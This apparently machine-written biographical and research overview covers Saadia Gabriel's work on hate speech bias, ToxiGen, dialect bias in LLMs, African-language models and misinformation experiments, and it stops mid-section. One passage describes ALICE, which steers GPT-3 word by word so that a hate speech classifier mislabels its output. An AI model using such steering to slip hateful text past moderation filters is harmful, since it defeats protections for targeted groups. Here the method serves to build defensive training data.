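# Saadia Gabriel: career and research, from the University of Washington to UCLA

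## Education, appointments, collaborators and honors

Saadia Gabriel is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She works in natural language processing (NLP), which builds systems to analyze and produce human language. She studies hate speech, misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not it is spread to deceive) and the safety of large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict and generate language from large amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. As of September 2026, according to the UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's notice *UCLA Computer Scientist Saadia Gabriel Receives Amazon Research Award to Advance AI* (2026), she directs the Misinformation, AI and Responsible Society (MARS) Lab, co-directs UCLA's NLP group and is an affiliate of the Ralph J. Bunche Center for African American Studies.

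### Training

Gabriel first wanted to study architecture and mathematics at Mount Holyoke College in Massachusetts, she told Alam (2024) in *UCLA professors named to Forbes 30 Under 30 list*. Then a seminar on wearable technology led her to make a jacket that charges phones from sunlight. In her 2022 CV, she calls the jacket the Turtle and lists a talk about it in fall 2013. She graduated summa cum laude in May 2017 with a BA in computer science and mathematics.

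Gabriel's earliest research was on automatically detecting birds in weather radar data, which shows flocks, including large swallow roosts, as well as rain. She worked on this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the summers of 2015 and 2016, first with a parametric statistical model and then with computer vision. Dan Sheldon advised her undergraduate thesis on modeling swallow roosts, and she is second author of a 2020 paper on the same problem with Zezhou Cheng, Sheldon and others.

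In fall 2017 she started a doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle, where she received a master's degree in December 2019 and a PhD in 2023. Her advisers were Yejin Choi from NLP and Franziska Roesner from computer security, according to the UW Security Lab's *Introducing Prof. Saadia Gabriel* (2023). The two fields fit together because people who deliberately spread falsehoods adapt to countermeasures, and security researchers study such opponents.

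Gabriel spent much of her doctorate at other laboratories. In summer 2019 she worked with Ajay Divakaran and Karan Sikka at SRI International on adding commonsense knowledge to systems that handle both images and text. From fall 2019 to summer 2020 she was an intern at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit in Seattle, on the Mosaic team led by her adviser, Choi. At Microsoft in summer 2020, she worked with Asli Celikyilmaz and Rahul Jha on measuring whether machine-written text stays true to its source. She returned to Microsoft in summer 2021 to work with Jay Stokes on detecting malicious code, and with Hamid Palangi, Dipankar Ray and Ece Kamar on detecting hate speech. Palangi, Ray and Kamar are also her co-authors on ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset of machine-written hateful and harmless statements that later helped put her on a Forbes list.

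### The dissertation and the early research aims

In *Socially Responsible and Factual Reasoning for Equitable AI Systems*, Gabriel (2023) argued that software for detecting false or harmful text makes mistakes because it cannot infer implied meaning or adjust to social context. For example, Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, gave a 60% probability of being toxic to a harmless sentence whose writer wished to visit a country without being taken for a terrorist, apparently because the classifier (a model that assigns a label to a text) gave one alarming word too much weight. Harmful text can also look harmless. GPT-3, an early LLM, wrote a cheerful thank-you note to "MGTOW", which seems innocent to anyone who does not know that MGTOW is a misogynistic online community.

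Her remedy has three steps. A researcher first draws up a fixed set of questions about a text, such as what its writer intends and what a reader might do after reading it. Crowdworkers then answer those questions for a large number of real texts. Finally the researcher trains a language model on the answers, adding to each input a "control token", a symbol that tells the model which question to answer. In her notation the model writes an answer *y* one word-piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it, on the text *x* and on the question, or "dimension", *d*:

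$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, d)$

The model's output depends on the dimension *d*. Given the false claim that water boiled with garlic cures coronavirus, and the dimension for actions, the model should produce something like "drink garlic water", which is not in the claim.

She reported mixed results. Classifiers were good at telling true content from false but had trouble with the implications. The automatic scores that researchers used to check the accuracy of machine-written summaries were also flawed. ROUGE, a common one, rated a summary with planted factual errors above the correct version. In her work on hate speech, she found that GPT-3 could write examples to fill gaps in existing training data. She left open whether a classifier's errors come from missing a sentence's implication or its plain meaning, and chose methods meant to help in either case. These findings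 concern models of GPT-3's generation, and the particular failures may not apply to current ones.

The document that sets out her program most directly is one she wrote near the end of the doctorate. There Gabriel, in *Research Statement*, named three aims:

- social commonsense reasoning, which in her work meant predicting how a text will affect the people who read it
- factuality in machine-written text, including better ways of measuring it
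- equity and inclusion in language models, so that systems for moderating content do not end up penalizing the groups they are supposed to protect

Gabriel planned to combine her work on falsehood with her work on hate. She reasoned that a significant share of the statements in ToxiGen made factual claims and that prejudice might help disinformation spread. She was also building a browser extension with Washington security researchers to show readers what a headline implies. She wanted to work with journalists and with grassroots organizations, including the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the African NLP community Masakhane and the Anti-Defamation League. DAIR's founder is a prominent critic of corporate money in AI. Work on African languages has since become one of Gabriel's main projects.

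### MIT, NYU and UCLA

On July 10, 2023, UCLA's Samueli engineering school announced in *UCLA Engineering Welcomes Five New Computer Science Faculty Members* that Gabriel would join as an assistant professor in July 2024. The appointment came under "Rising to the Challenge", a UCLA initiative that Chancellor Gene Block and Provost Emily Carter announced in June 2020. The Bunche Center and the Department of African American Studies lead the initiative, which included a plan to hire, over five years, ten faculty members whose scholarship addresses Black experiences.

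In the year between, she held two overlapping posts, which is why short biographies list them in different orders. By July 2023 she was a postdoctoral fellow in the Healthy ML group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she worked with Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care. In September she also became a faculty fellow at New York University's (NYU) Center for Data Science. On her website from that period, she described both positions in the present tense. At NYU she co-taught a data science capstone, which she called her first class as a professor.

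Each place influenced her later work. At NYU she joined the Alignment Research Group and the Center for Responsible AI. NYU CDS's *CDS Celebrates Saadia Gabriel, Forbes 30 Under 30 Honoree* mentions debate as a way to oversee AI and uses of AI in mental health among the subjects she took up there. She also worked on AI in mental health with Ghassemi. Neither subject had been among the three aims of her research statement.

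Accounts differ on where the MARS Lab began. NYU CDS traced its "roots" to Gabriel's doctoral years at Washington, but it was describing where the ideas originated and called her the lab's founder. Alam, writing for UCLA's student newspaper in February 2024, placed the lab at MIT. In January 2026, the notice for a talk at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, SRI's *Human in the machine* (2026), called her the founder of "UCLA's" lab. (This SRI is unrelated to the SRI where she interned.) Gabriel's own account is preferable. She wrote in 2023 that she would run the lab "At NYU and UCLA", so it most likely started at NYU that year and moved with her. Alam may have placed it at MIT because Gabriel still held a post there, or because the lab's first web page includes an undergraduate whom she and Ghassemi advised together.

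On that page, MARS Lab says its goal is to understand how AI reflects and affects human belief systems. Gabriel added that she wanted impactful work without wearing students out, and that she expected them to learn to do research independently.

### Collaborators

Gabriel wrote nearly all her papers with others, often the same few people. Choi, her most frequent collaborator, co-authored nine of the eleven peer-reviewed papers in Gabriel's 2022 CV. Most of those papers involve commonsense reasoning, which was the focus of Choi's Mosaic team. Gabriel is first author of five of the eleven. Roesner co-authored only one, the 2022 study of how readers react to headlines, but the browser extension was also to be built in her security group.

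Maarten Sap may have introduced Gabriel to the subject of toxic language, and he led her first papers on it. These were a 2019 study of racial bias in hate speech detection, with Gabriel as third author, and *Social Bias Frames* (2020), a scheme for describing what an offensive remark implies, with Gabriel as second author. He later supervised students jointly with her. Palangi, whom she met through Microsoft by 2021, provided a way to move academic work into industrial use. Thomas Hartvigsen is first author of ToxiGen, and Gabriel is second. Palangi and Hartvigsen have continued to work with her and are co-authors of ModelCitizens, a 2025 study of how different communities judge toxic language. Palangi and Choi both worked on her group's 2025 study of AI debate. Ghassemi brought in health care as a subject and is also a co-author of the group's simulation of how content spreads on social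 media.

Since Gabriel moved to UCLA, the order of authors on her papers has reversed. Her students now come first and she comes last, which in this field usually marks the supervisor. Salman Rahman, who began working with her as a doctoral student at NYU, led the debate study. Genglin Liu led the social media simulation, Ashima Suvarna led ModelCitizens, and Sheriff Issaka works with her on African languages. In the student newspaper the Daily Bruin's *UCLA researcher awarded $250,000 grant to increase AI accessibility* (2026), Liu said that the increasing pace of publication in AI "leaves gaps in your research rigor", and that Gabriel's insistence on experiment and observation had pushed him to question his own assumptions. Speaking to Alam, Rahman praised Gabriel's detailed feedback. Students seldom criticize their supervisor to a reporter, so both remarks are weak evidence, though Liu's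 is more specific about how she works.

### Honors

Short biographies tend not to distinguish Gabriel's awards from her nominations. The table lists them separately, and also separates her individual honors from those she shared with co-authors.

| Year | Honor | Kind | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Phi Beta Kappa; Weaver Award for Computer Science and Math | Undergraduate honors | Her own |
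| 2017 | ARCS Foundation Fellowship; David Notkin Endowed Graduate Fellowship | Fellowships | Her own |
| 2019 | Best short paper, Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, for the racial bias study | Nomination | Shared; third of five authors |
| 2019 | Best paper, IROS robotics conference, for *Early Fusion for Goal Directed Robotic Vision* | Nomination | Shared; third of seven authors |
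| 2020 | Best paper, West Coast NLP (WeCNLP) summit, for *Social Bias Frames* | Award | Shared; second of six authors |
| 2021 | Google-LEAP Fellowship | Fellowship | Her own |
| 2023 | Forbes 30 Under 30, science, 2024 list | Listing | Her own |
| 2025 | Google Research Scholar award; Google ML and Systems Junior Faculty Award | Research funding | Her own, for her group |
| 2026 | Senior Area Chair Highlights Award, ACL conference, for work on African languages | Award | Shared with Issaka |
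| 2026 | Amazon Research Award | Computing credits | Her own, for work with Issaka |

Gabriel's CV lists her 2019 ACL nomination as "best paper", while her research statement and the University of Chicago's notice for a 2023 talk, *Socially Responsible and Factual Reasoning for Equitable AI Systems* (2023), use the fuller wording "best short paper". The notice also specifies that her IROS nomination was for the RoboCup best paper. *Social Bias Frames* appeared at ACL but won its prize at WeCNLP, a regional meeting. In 2021, MIT also selected her for Rising Stars, a workshop for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science (MIT, *Saadia Gabriel*).

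Sources date the Forbes listing to either 2023 or 2024 because the magazine announced its 2024 list in November 2023. Her faculty profile, UCLA Samueli's *Saadia Gabriel*, uses 2023. Forbes chose her for tools that improve online safety, and the school's announcement, *Two UCLA Computer Science Professors Named to Forbes 30 Under 30 List* (2023), credits her with developing (De)ToxiGen "in collaboration with Microsoft researchers". That wording is generous, since she was the second of six authors on the ToxiGen paper, after Hartvigsen.

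### Funding

As a doctoral student, Gabriel had both public and private funding. In her dissertation she thanked the National Science Foundation (NSF), the military research agency DARPA, Google, Microsoft Research and the Washington Research Foundation. In summer 2023, MIT and the AI company Cohere together gave her $61,000. By August 2026, she told the Daily Bruin, she was "all industry funded." She added that she thought this was becoming typical in computer science and that the government had placed many restrictions on federal funding.

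In July 2025, during a dispute with UCLA, the Trump administration froze $584 million of the university's research grants. A federal judge restored most of the money within two months. UCLA's *2025 Federal Administration Transition* (2025) dates the return of the NSF grants to August and that of the National Institutes of Health grants to late September. In November the same judge ruled that the government could not freeze the university's grants or threaten to. Most of the money had therefore been back for almost a year when Gabriel spoke, and the Daily Bruin did not report that she had lost a grant. Her remark fits better with the wider problem she described to the paper, delays in paying out federal grants, which would most affect someone starting a laboratory.

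Gabriel has received research awards from Google and Amazon, according to USC CAIS's *Saadia Gabriel Seminar* (2026), the notice for a talk at the University of Southern California. She announced on her homepage in June 2025 that Google had given her group a Research Scholar award and an ML and Systems Junior Faculty award. The junior faculty award is worth $100,000, which the recipient can spend without restriction. It went to more than 50 assistant professors at 27 American universities, according to Vahdat (2025), in *A new award from Google for ML and systems pioneers in academia*. Her Research Scholar grant was probably around $60,000. Two winners at the University of Waterloo each received that amount, according to the university's *CS professors receive Google Research Scholar Program funding* (2025), and it is close to the average award if $4.7 million went to 81 projects, as Gardner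 (2025) reported in *Beyond the Research Scholar program*.

Amazon awarded Gabriel $250,000 in computing credits to develop models for African languages, more than any grant she had received before. The credits came through Build on Trainium, a $110 million program that supports research on Amazon's Trainium chips, and she was one of 34 recipients at 30 universities. The program has also paid for 14 fellows in UCLA engineering, and another 28 engineering doctoral students there held Amazon fellowships in the winter quarter of 2026.

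Gabriel studies the behavior of language models, and companies that sell them now pay for her research. No published discussion deals with her case, but the general question of corporate influence on research has come up at UCLA. In the Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), student columnist Amelia Zai named Amazon among the partners of UCLA computer science labs and urged such labs to weigh the harms of their work. She was more concerned about the race to build ever more powerful systems than about whether a sponsor can influence a study. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, addressed corporate influence more directly. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that AI research is "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that its incentives must be separated from corporations and the military, starting with where the money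 comes from.

Gabriel's record offers some reassurance about her company funding. The 2019 paper on racial bias criticized classifiers of the kind behind Google's Perspective, and Google still gave her a fellowship in 2021 and two more awards in 2025. Google does not tie the 2025 money to a particular result, and the Amazon project does not test an Amazon product. The choice of subject is a harder worry, because outsiders cannot check which studies a researcher decided not to start because nobody would pay for them or because they might annoy a funder.

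Gebru and Gabriel also differ over what the money is needed for. Gebru finds hope in very small organizations such as Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds language revitalization tools on a small budget. Gabriel wants to train models that handle both speech and text in dozens of African languages. She told the Daily Bruin that academics are "very resource constrained" and that company partnerships let them do more.

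## Hate speech detection, dialect bias and under-represented languages

Companies usually train hate speech detectors on posts that people have labeled. When these annotators misread a dialect, the software learns their mistakes. In her first study of hate speech, Gabriel and her co-authors looked for this problem with African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak.

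### Racial bias in the training data

Google's Perspective tool once gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues used this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) and asked whether such scores originate with the annotators who label training data.

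They examined two collections of tweets that many researchers used to train hate speech detectors. Annotators had sorted about 25,000 tweets in one into "hate speech", "offensive" and "none", and about 100,000 in the other into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "none". To estimate dialect, they used an existing statistical model of which words are typical of African American English, built from census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. Tweets that scored high for the dialect were much more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) or "abusive" (0.35). The correlation with the harsher labels was weak, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful".

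The team then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its mistakes on tweets in the two dialects.

| Training data | Mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Non-offensive tweet classed as "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Hateful or offensive tweet classed as "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Non-abusive tweet classed as "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
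| 100,000 tweets | Hateful, abusive or spam tweet classed as "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too strict with tweets in African American English and too lenient with White-aligned tweets, which overall accuracy did not show. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. Both figures can hold only if annotators had labeled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive, so that the classifier was usually right when it flagged one. The tweets in that collection came from searching Twitter for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which brings in few harmless tweets.

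Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on other sets of tweets. In a set of 56 million, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. In a second set, from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors.

The smaller gap in the survey data is the better evidence because the survey relies on self-reported race instead of the dialect model. The model counts words, and some of the words it associates with African American English are swearwords, which annotators may rate as toxic whoever writes them. The model is also a rough proxy for race, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with self-reported race in the survey. Both comparisons assume that tweets by one group are on average no more toxic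 than tweets by the other, an assumption the team stated but did not test.

In her research statement, Gabriel wrote that classifiers amplify the bias in their training data. The 2019 experiments show that classifiers reproduce this bias on new tweets, but Sap and colleagues did not measure whether it was larger in the predictions than in the labels. "Amplify" is therefore a slightly stronger claim than their results support.

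To test whether better instructions could fix the labels, the team showed 1,351 of the tweets to three groups of new workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race. The instructions about race also made workers less likely to take offense themselves (18.0% against 26.9%), while showing the dialect had no clear effect on that question.

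Three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues conceded that some may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no independent measure of which tweets were harmless. It therefore shows that context makes annotators more lenient, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

Other language software had similar problems. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), a separate study, cites earlier evidence that widely used language identification programs were more likely to misclassify African American English as non-English.

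### Implied meaning and ToxiGen

For *Social Bias Frames* (2020), Sap, Gabriel and others asked annotators to write out what was wrong with a post, which a label such as "offensive" does not explain. For example, the statement "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women candidates are less qualified. The team collected 150,000 annotations of social media posts, covering about a thousand demographic groups. Models trained on them were fairly good at detecting that a post was biased (an F1 score of 80%, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) but bad at explaining how.

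That dataset was flawed too, because more than 93% of its posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic. A classifier could therefore do well by treating any mention of them as a sign of hate. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) cited the figure in *ToxiGen* as an example of a general problem. People who collect posts by searching for keywords find many slurs and few harmless mentions of minorities. They also miss implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs or open insults. In the two tweet collections from the 2019 study, only 30.2% and 26.1% of posts contained no profanity.

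The team had GPT-3 write the missing text. For each of 13 groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities, they gathered harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and hateful ones from Reddit and hate forums. They gave GPT-3 a handful of examples of one kind and had it write more. They read the output and added the best sentences to the examples, repeating this until they had 20 to 50 harmless sentences for each group and a matching hateful set. The finished dataset has 274,186 statements, about half of them hateful, and 98.2% contain no profanity.

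About 5% of the statements come from a second method, ALICE, which pits GPT-3 against an existing hate speech classifier. As GPT-3 writes, the program ranks each possible next word *w* by a weighted sum:

$\log p(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) \propto \lambda_L \log p_{LM}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{CLF}(w_{0:i+1})$

ALICE scores each candidate word using two terms, which the team weighted equally at 0.5 each. The first is high when GPT-3 assigns the word a high probability as a continuation. The second is high when the classifier would give the sentence the wrong label, such as "harmless" after a hateful prompt. The classifier mislabeled 26.4% of ALICE's sentences, compared with 16.8% of ordinary GPT-3 output.

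To check quality, three annotators rated each of 792 statements. A majority judged 90.5% of the statements to be human-written. All three agreed on the toxicity of 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%.

ToxiGen labels whatever GPT-3 wrote after hateful examples as toxic. When the team compared its labels with human ratings, output generated without ALICE was non-toxic 95.2% of the time for harmless prompts, but toxic only 67.7% of the time for hateful prompts. With ALICE, the share rated toxic for hateful prompts was 40.3%, because steering a sentence toward the label "harmless" often does make it harmless. The comparison used only 62 hateful prompts, but if it is typical, about a third of the statements labeled toxic are not toxic to a human reader, and the team trained its classifiers on those labels.

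The training still helped. The team measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On posts written by people, the AUC of HateBERT, an existing classifier, rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on *Social Bias Frames*, from 0.60 to 0.67 on a set of implicitly hateful tweets, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate, a set written to trick classifiers. A second classifier gained 0.05 to 0.09. On ToxiGen's own test statements, HateBERT rose from 0.57 to 0.96. This much larger gain suggests that the classifier partly learned how GPT-3 writes when prompted for hate, which is of limited use on a real forum.

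Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged that a dataset of this size "can naturally be noisy" and that others could use their method to produce hate speech, but argued that ignoring the risk of misuse would not remove it. Some later users have cleaned the data first. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023), which aimed to identify the targets of hateful posts, used 1,608 statements from the human-rated portion of ToxiGen after dropping those that had low toxicity or on which annotators disagreed.

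The dataset may also have reached commercial products. NYU CDS wrote that (De)ToxiGen, a hate speech detector built on the data, is "now used in production by both Meta and Microsoft". In her earlier research statement, Gabriel named only Microsoft Research and described the use as still to come. Neither statement comes from Microsoft or Meta, so the claim about production is best attributed to NYU. It is easy to believe for Microsoft, whose Azure AI Platform sponsored the project and supplied the computing, but there is less support for it in Meta's case.

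### Whose judgment counts

ToxiGen's human ratings do not show whether the raters belonged to the groups the statements were about. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), with Gabriel as last author, studied how much group membership matters. They took 2,520 ToxiGen statements about eight groups and recruited 828 annotators in the United States. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each statement from 1 to 5, with anything above 3 counting as toxic.

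Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Usually, outsiders saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. The same was true of posts about Black people, which fits the 2019 finding, although that study looked at how people write and this one at whom they write about. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognized. Telling outside annotators to be more lenient would therefore lead them to miss more of the harm in posts about Asian people.

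The team also tested whether the surrounding conversation changes how people judge a post. GPT-4o wrote a comment to go before each post and another to follow it, in hostile and friendly versions. After discarding poor examples, the team had 4,302 posts with context. With context, group members and outsiders agreed more often about posts on Black and Asian people and less often about posts on the other groups. Context also exposed harm that annotators had overlooked in posts about Muslims, Black people and women, while for the other groups it tended to change "toxic" labels to "non-toxic".

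Suvarna and colleagues then trained two open models, from the Llama and Gemma families, to predict the members' ratings. They compared both with existing tools on 669 posts, and the Llama version, LlamaCitizen, did best.

| Model | Accuracy, all test posts | Accuracy, posts with context |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.3% | 59.2% |
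| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| LlamaCitizen 8B | 75.2% | 74.5% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would score around 60%. Perspective did slightly worse. LlamaCitizen did clearly better but still got one post in four wrong. On three other datasets, it improved on the untrained Llama by 2 to 4 points.

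The paper recommends members' ratings as the standard for this kind of work, but its evidence for this is weaker. The same Llama model scored 72.3% when the team trained it on outsiders' ratings and 74.9% when they trained it on a majority vote of everyone. Training it on members' ratings beat the majority vote by only 0.3 points, or two posts out of 669, even though the test uses members' ratings as the right answers. There is a good moral argument for asking the people a post is about, but asking everyone improved accuracy about as much.

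Suvarna and colleagues list several limits. Averages for a group hide differences among its members, the dataset ignores people who belong to more than one group, and machine-written context is less realistic than real threads. The posts, which come from ToxiGen, are also machine-written. Results from a real platform would be more useful than another round of training on this data.

### Dialect bias in language models

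A later study shows that the dialect problem found in the small neural classifiers of 2019 also occurs in large language models (LLMs). In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), with Gabriel as third of seven authors, gave seven LLMs the same exam questions in Standard American English and in African American English. The questions comprised 2,850 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects and 1,333 logic problems.

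An LLM translated the questions, following rules for 11 features of African American grammar. The team left out phonetic spellings such as "dat", which they considered unsuitable for written text. Native speakers preferred its translations to those of an earlier converter about three times out of four and rated their realism at 7.97 out of 10.

Every model scored lower on the African American English version in every category. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy fell by about 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 in logic. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science. The team also asked each model 100 questions ten times each, and the models' answers were less consistent in African American English.

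The explanations were also easier to read, by 5 to 11 points on a standard readability scale, roughly the difference between college and high school text. They contained more positive and social words and less language expressing certainty. The fall in accuracy is the more serious finding, since some readers might welcome a simpler explanation.

Translation accounts for some of that 14-point fall, but not all of it. When the team converted questions back into Standard American English, 93.7% kept their meaning, so only about 6% may have become harder or unanswerable. It is harder to settle whether anyone would phrase a university exam question this way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conversions may miss the nuance of natural speech, and only 12 people rated the conversions.

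The team narrowed the gap by prompting the models to answer as an expert teacher, consider cultural context, recognize the dialect and keep the explanation at the same level. Together, these instructions cut GPT-4's gap from 10.7 points to 4.8 and GPT-3.5's from 6.8 to 2.9. A user would have to know about the problem to write such a prompt, so the remedy is more practical for companies than for the people affected.

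All seven models are now well behind the best ones, and the gap may be much larger or smaller in current models. Researchers were still publishing on the problem in 2026, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. The first cites GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, so it may reveal little about newer systems.

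### African languages

African American English is close to the language that models handle best. Most African languages are harder for models because there is little text in them to learn from. Gabriel works on this problem with her doctoral student Sheriff Issaka, who founded the African Languages Lab and leads its research, according to the trade magazine MultiLingual. Their project at UCLA is called MANSA and now runs on computing credits from Amazon. Issaka's team at the lab had previously built an LLM called MansaLLM.

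The first task is to collect data. *The African Languages Lab* (Issaka, Wang et al., 2025), which lists Gabriel last of twenty authors, describes a collection of 19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and 12,628 hours of speech in 40 languages. It reports a gain of 15.34 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares machine translations with human ones. UCLA Samueli reported in September 2026 that the researchers want to reach 50 billion tokens and more than 15,000 hours of validated speech over five years. The collection described in 2025 has less than half of the text they want and, if both speech counts use the same standard, most of the speech.

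Gabriel's lab built a mobile app to collect speech and text from native speakers. She told the Daily Bruin that the work will include recordings from areas where many people cannot read, and that web data alone gives a "very narrow view of the world". The researchers plan to test their models on languages from five groups, ranging from the very large Niger-Congo family to the small Khoe-Kwadi.

Another problem is telling whether a model works in a language that has no test. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), with Gabriel again as last author, counted fewer than 30 languages, out of about 7,000, with broad tests that are not machine translations. Sentences with reliable translations exist for about 200 languages, so the team asked whether a model that translates well into a language also does well at other tasks in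 it.

The researchers scored 14 models' translations from English with seven measures, then compared those scores, language by language, with each model's results on nine tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. For Phi-4, the model they present in most detail, the typical correlation was 0.91 with the best translation measure and 0.79 with BLEU. On a reading test in 115 languages, the correlation reached 0.94.

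Some of these correlations probably overstate how well the method works. The passages in the reading test come from one of the collections that the team used to score translation, so the two tests share material. The correlation was even higher, at 0.97, with a commonsense test that other researchers had translated by machine into 30 languages. Where machine translation is poor, the questions will be garbled, and a model's score will fall whether or not it understands the language. The correlation was weaker on INCLUDE (0.62), which tests regional knowledge in 44 languages. On a test of logical inference in African languages, a translation measure designed for those languages had a correlation of only about 0.4, although another measure reached nearly 0.8.

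Issaka and colleagues propose using translation only as a first screening, followed by proper tests where it matters. This is sensible because a model that cannot translate into Wolof is unlikely to reason well in it, but a good translation score is much weaker evidence that it can.

In 2026 the project won a Senior Area Chair Highlights Award at ACL, the field's main conference. The award recognizes qualities such as originality, technical excellence and potential impact, according to UKP Lab, a German research group that also won one (*Two UKP papers honored at ACL 2026 in San Diego!*, 2026). UCLA Samueli credited the award to Gabriel and Issaka's "recent work on the project" without naming a paper. The translation study's authors and date fit, but identifying it as the winner is still a guess.

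## How readers react to misinformation and what might counter it

Gabriel applied the method of *Social Bias Frames*, writing out what a text implies, to news headlines. She then tested whether explanations help readers recognize false headlines, and later supervised a simulation of how false stories spread.

### What a headline implies

Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues (2021), in *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, which Gabriel presented at the ACL conference in 2022, recorded six things about each headline:

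- what the writer seems to be implying
- how a reader would feel
- what a reader might do
- how likely people are to read or share the article, from 1 to 5
- whether the headline looks real or false to the annotator
- whether it is in fact real or false

Gabriel's garlic-water example shows why a reader's likely action has its own entry. Labeling a claim "false" does not show that people who believe it may act on it.

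The 25,164 headlines and claims covered Covid-19 (11,757), climate change (12,733) and cancer (674). The annotators were 80 American crowdworkers who had shown they could usually tell real headlines from false ones, so the dataset mostly reflects how careful readers react. The true-or-false labels vary in quality. Fact-checkers had reviewed the false Covid-19 claims one by one, but many climate headlines were labelled by their outlet's general reliability, so true headlines from unreliable outlets may be labelled false.

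The team trained GPT-2 and T5, two language models from 2019, to fill in the entries for new headlines. The models often misjudged what a headline implied. One false story said that Thai police had arrested a cat for breaking curfew. An annotator took it to imply that "governments are ludicrous and obtuse", while GPT-2 wrote "animals can be dangerous". Models were better at judging whether a headline was real. The best, a 2020 version of the language model BERT with extra training on tweets about Covid-19, had an F1 score of 85%, compared with 75% for the annotators. On cancer headlines, a subject missing from the original training, GPT-2 scored 66%, which rose to 87% after training on 574 examples.

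To test whether the implications help readers, the team asked workers from the same pool to rate how trustworthy 196 headlines were, half of them real. The workers then read a model's one-sentence statement of what the writer was implying and rated the headline again. A useful sentence would raise trust in real news and lower it in false news. Only the smaller of two T5 models had that effect, and the change in trust correlated weakly (0.24) with whether the headline was real. For the larger T5 and GPT-2, the correlation was close to zero. With most of the models, trust fell for both real and false news.

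In her research statement, Gabriel wrote that readers trusted false headlines less after seeing the implications. She did not mention that they also trusted real news less, and a tool that makes people doubt everything is of little use. Even the one good result may be due to chance, because its p-value of 0.018 rises to 0.054, just above the usual threshold, after a standard correction for testing three models.

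### Labels, explanations and personalization

Gabriel tested explanations on a larger scale in work from her MIT fellowship. For *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) built a simulated news feed that resembled Facebook and X. Each participant saw five headlines, drawn at random from 188 true and 185 false ones, and had to like, share or flag at least three. A "Find out more" button opened a pop-up that said whether the headline was true. The team recruited 9,262 Americans through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 4,950 of them passed its checks for attention and effort. It randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the pop-up.

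| Pop-up | Accuracy, before and after | False posts shared, before and after | False posts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 55.0%, 79.3% | 5.1%, 4.2% | 4.4%, 21.4% |
| Label, credited to an AI model | 51.9%, 91.0% | 9.6%, 17.0% | 2.8%, 29.0% |
| Label, credited to human fact-checkers | 55.8%, 90.0% | 2.4%, 5.6% | 5.3%, 4.2% |
| Label with a reaction frame from GPT-2 (2019) | 55.1%, 95.8% | 4.6%, 0.0% | 3.8%, 1.0% |
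| Label with an explanation from GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 52.2%, 93.9% | 3.7%, 7.3% | 3.1%, 38.2% |

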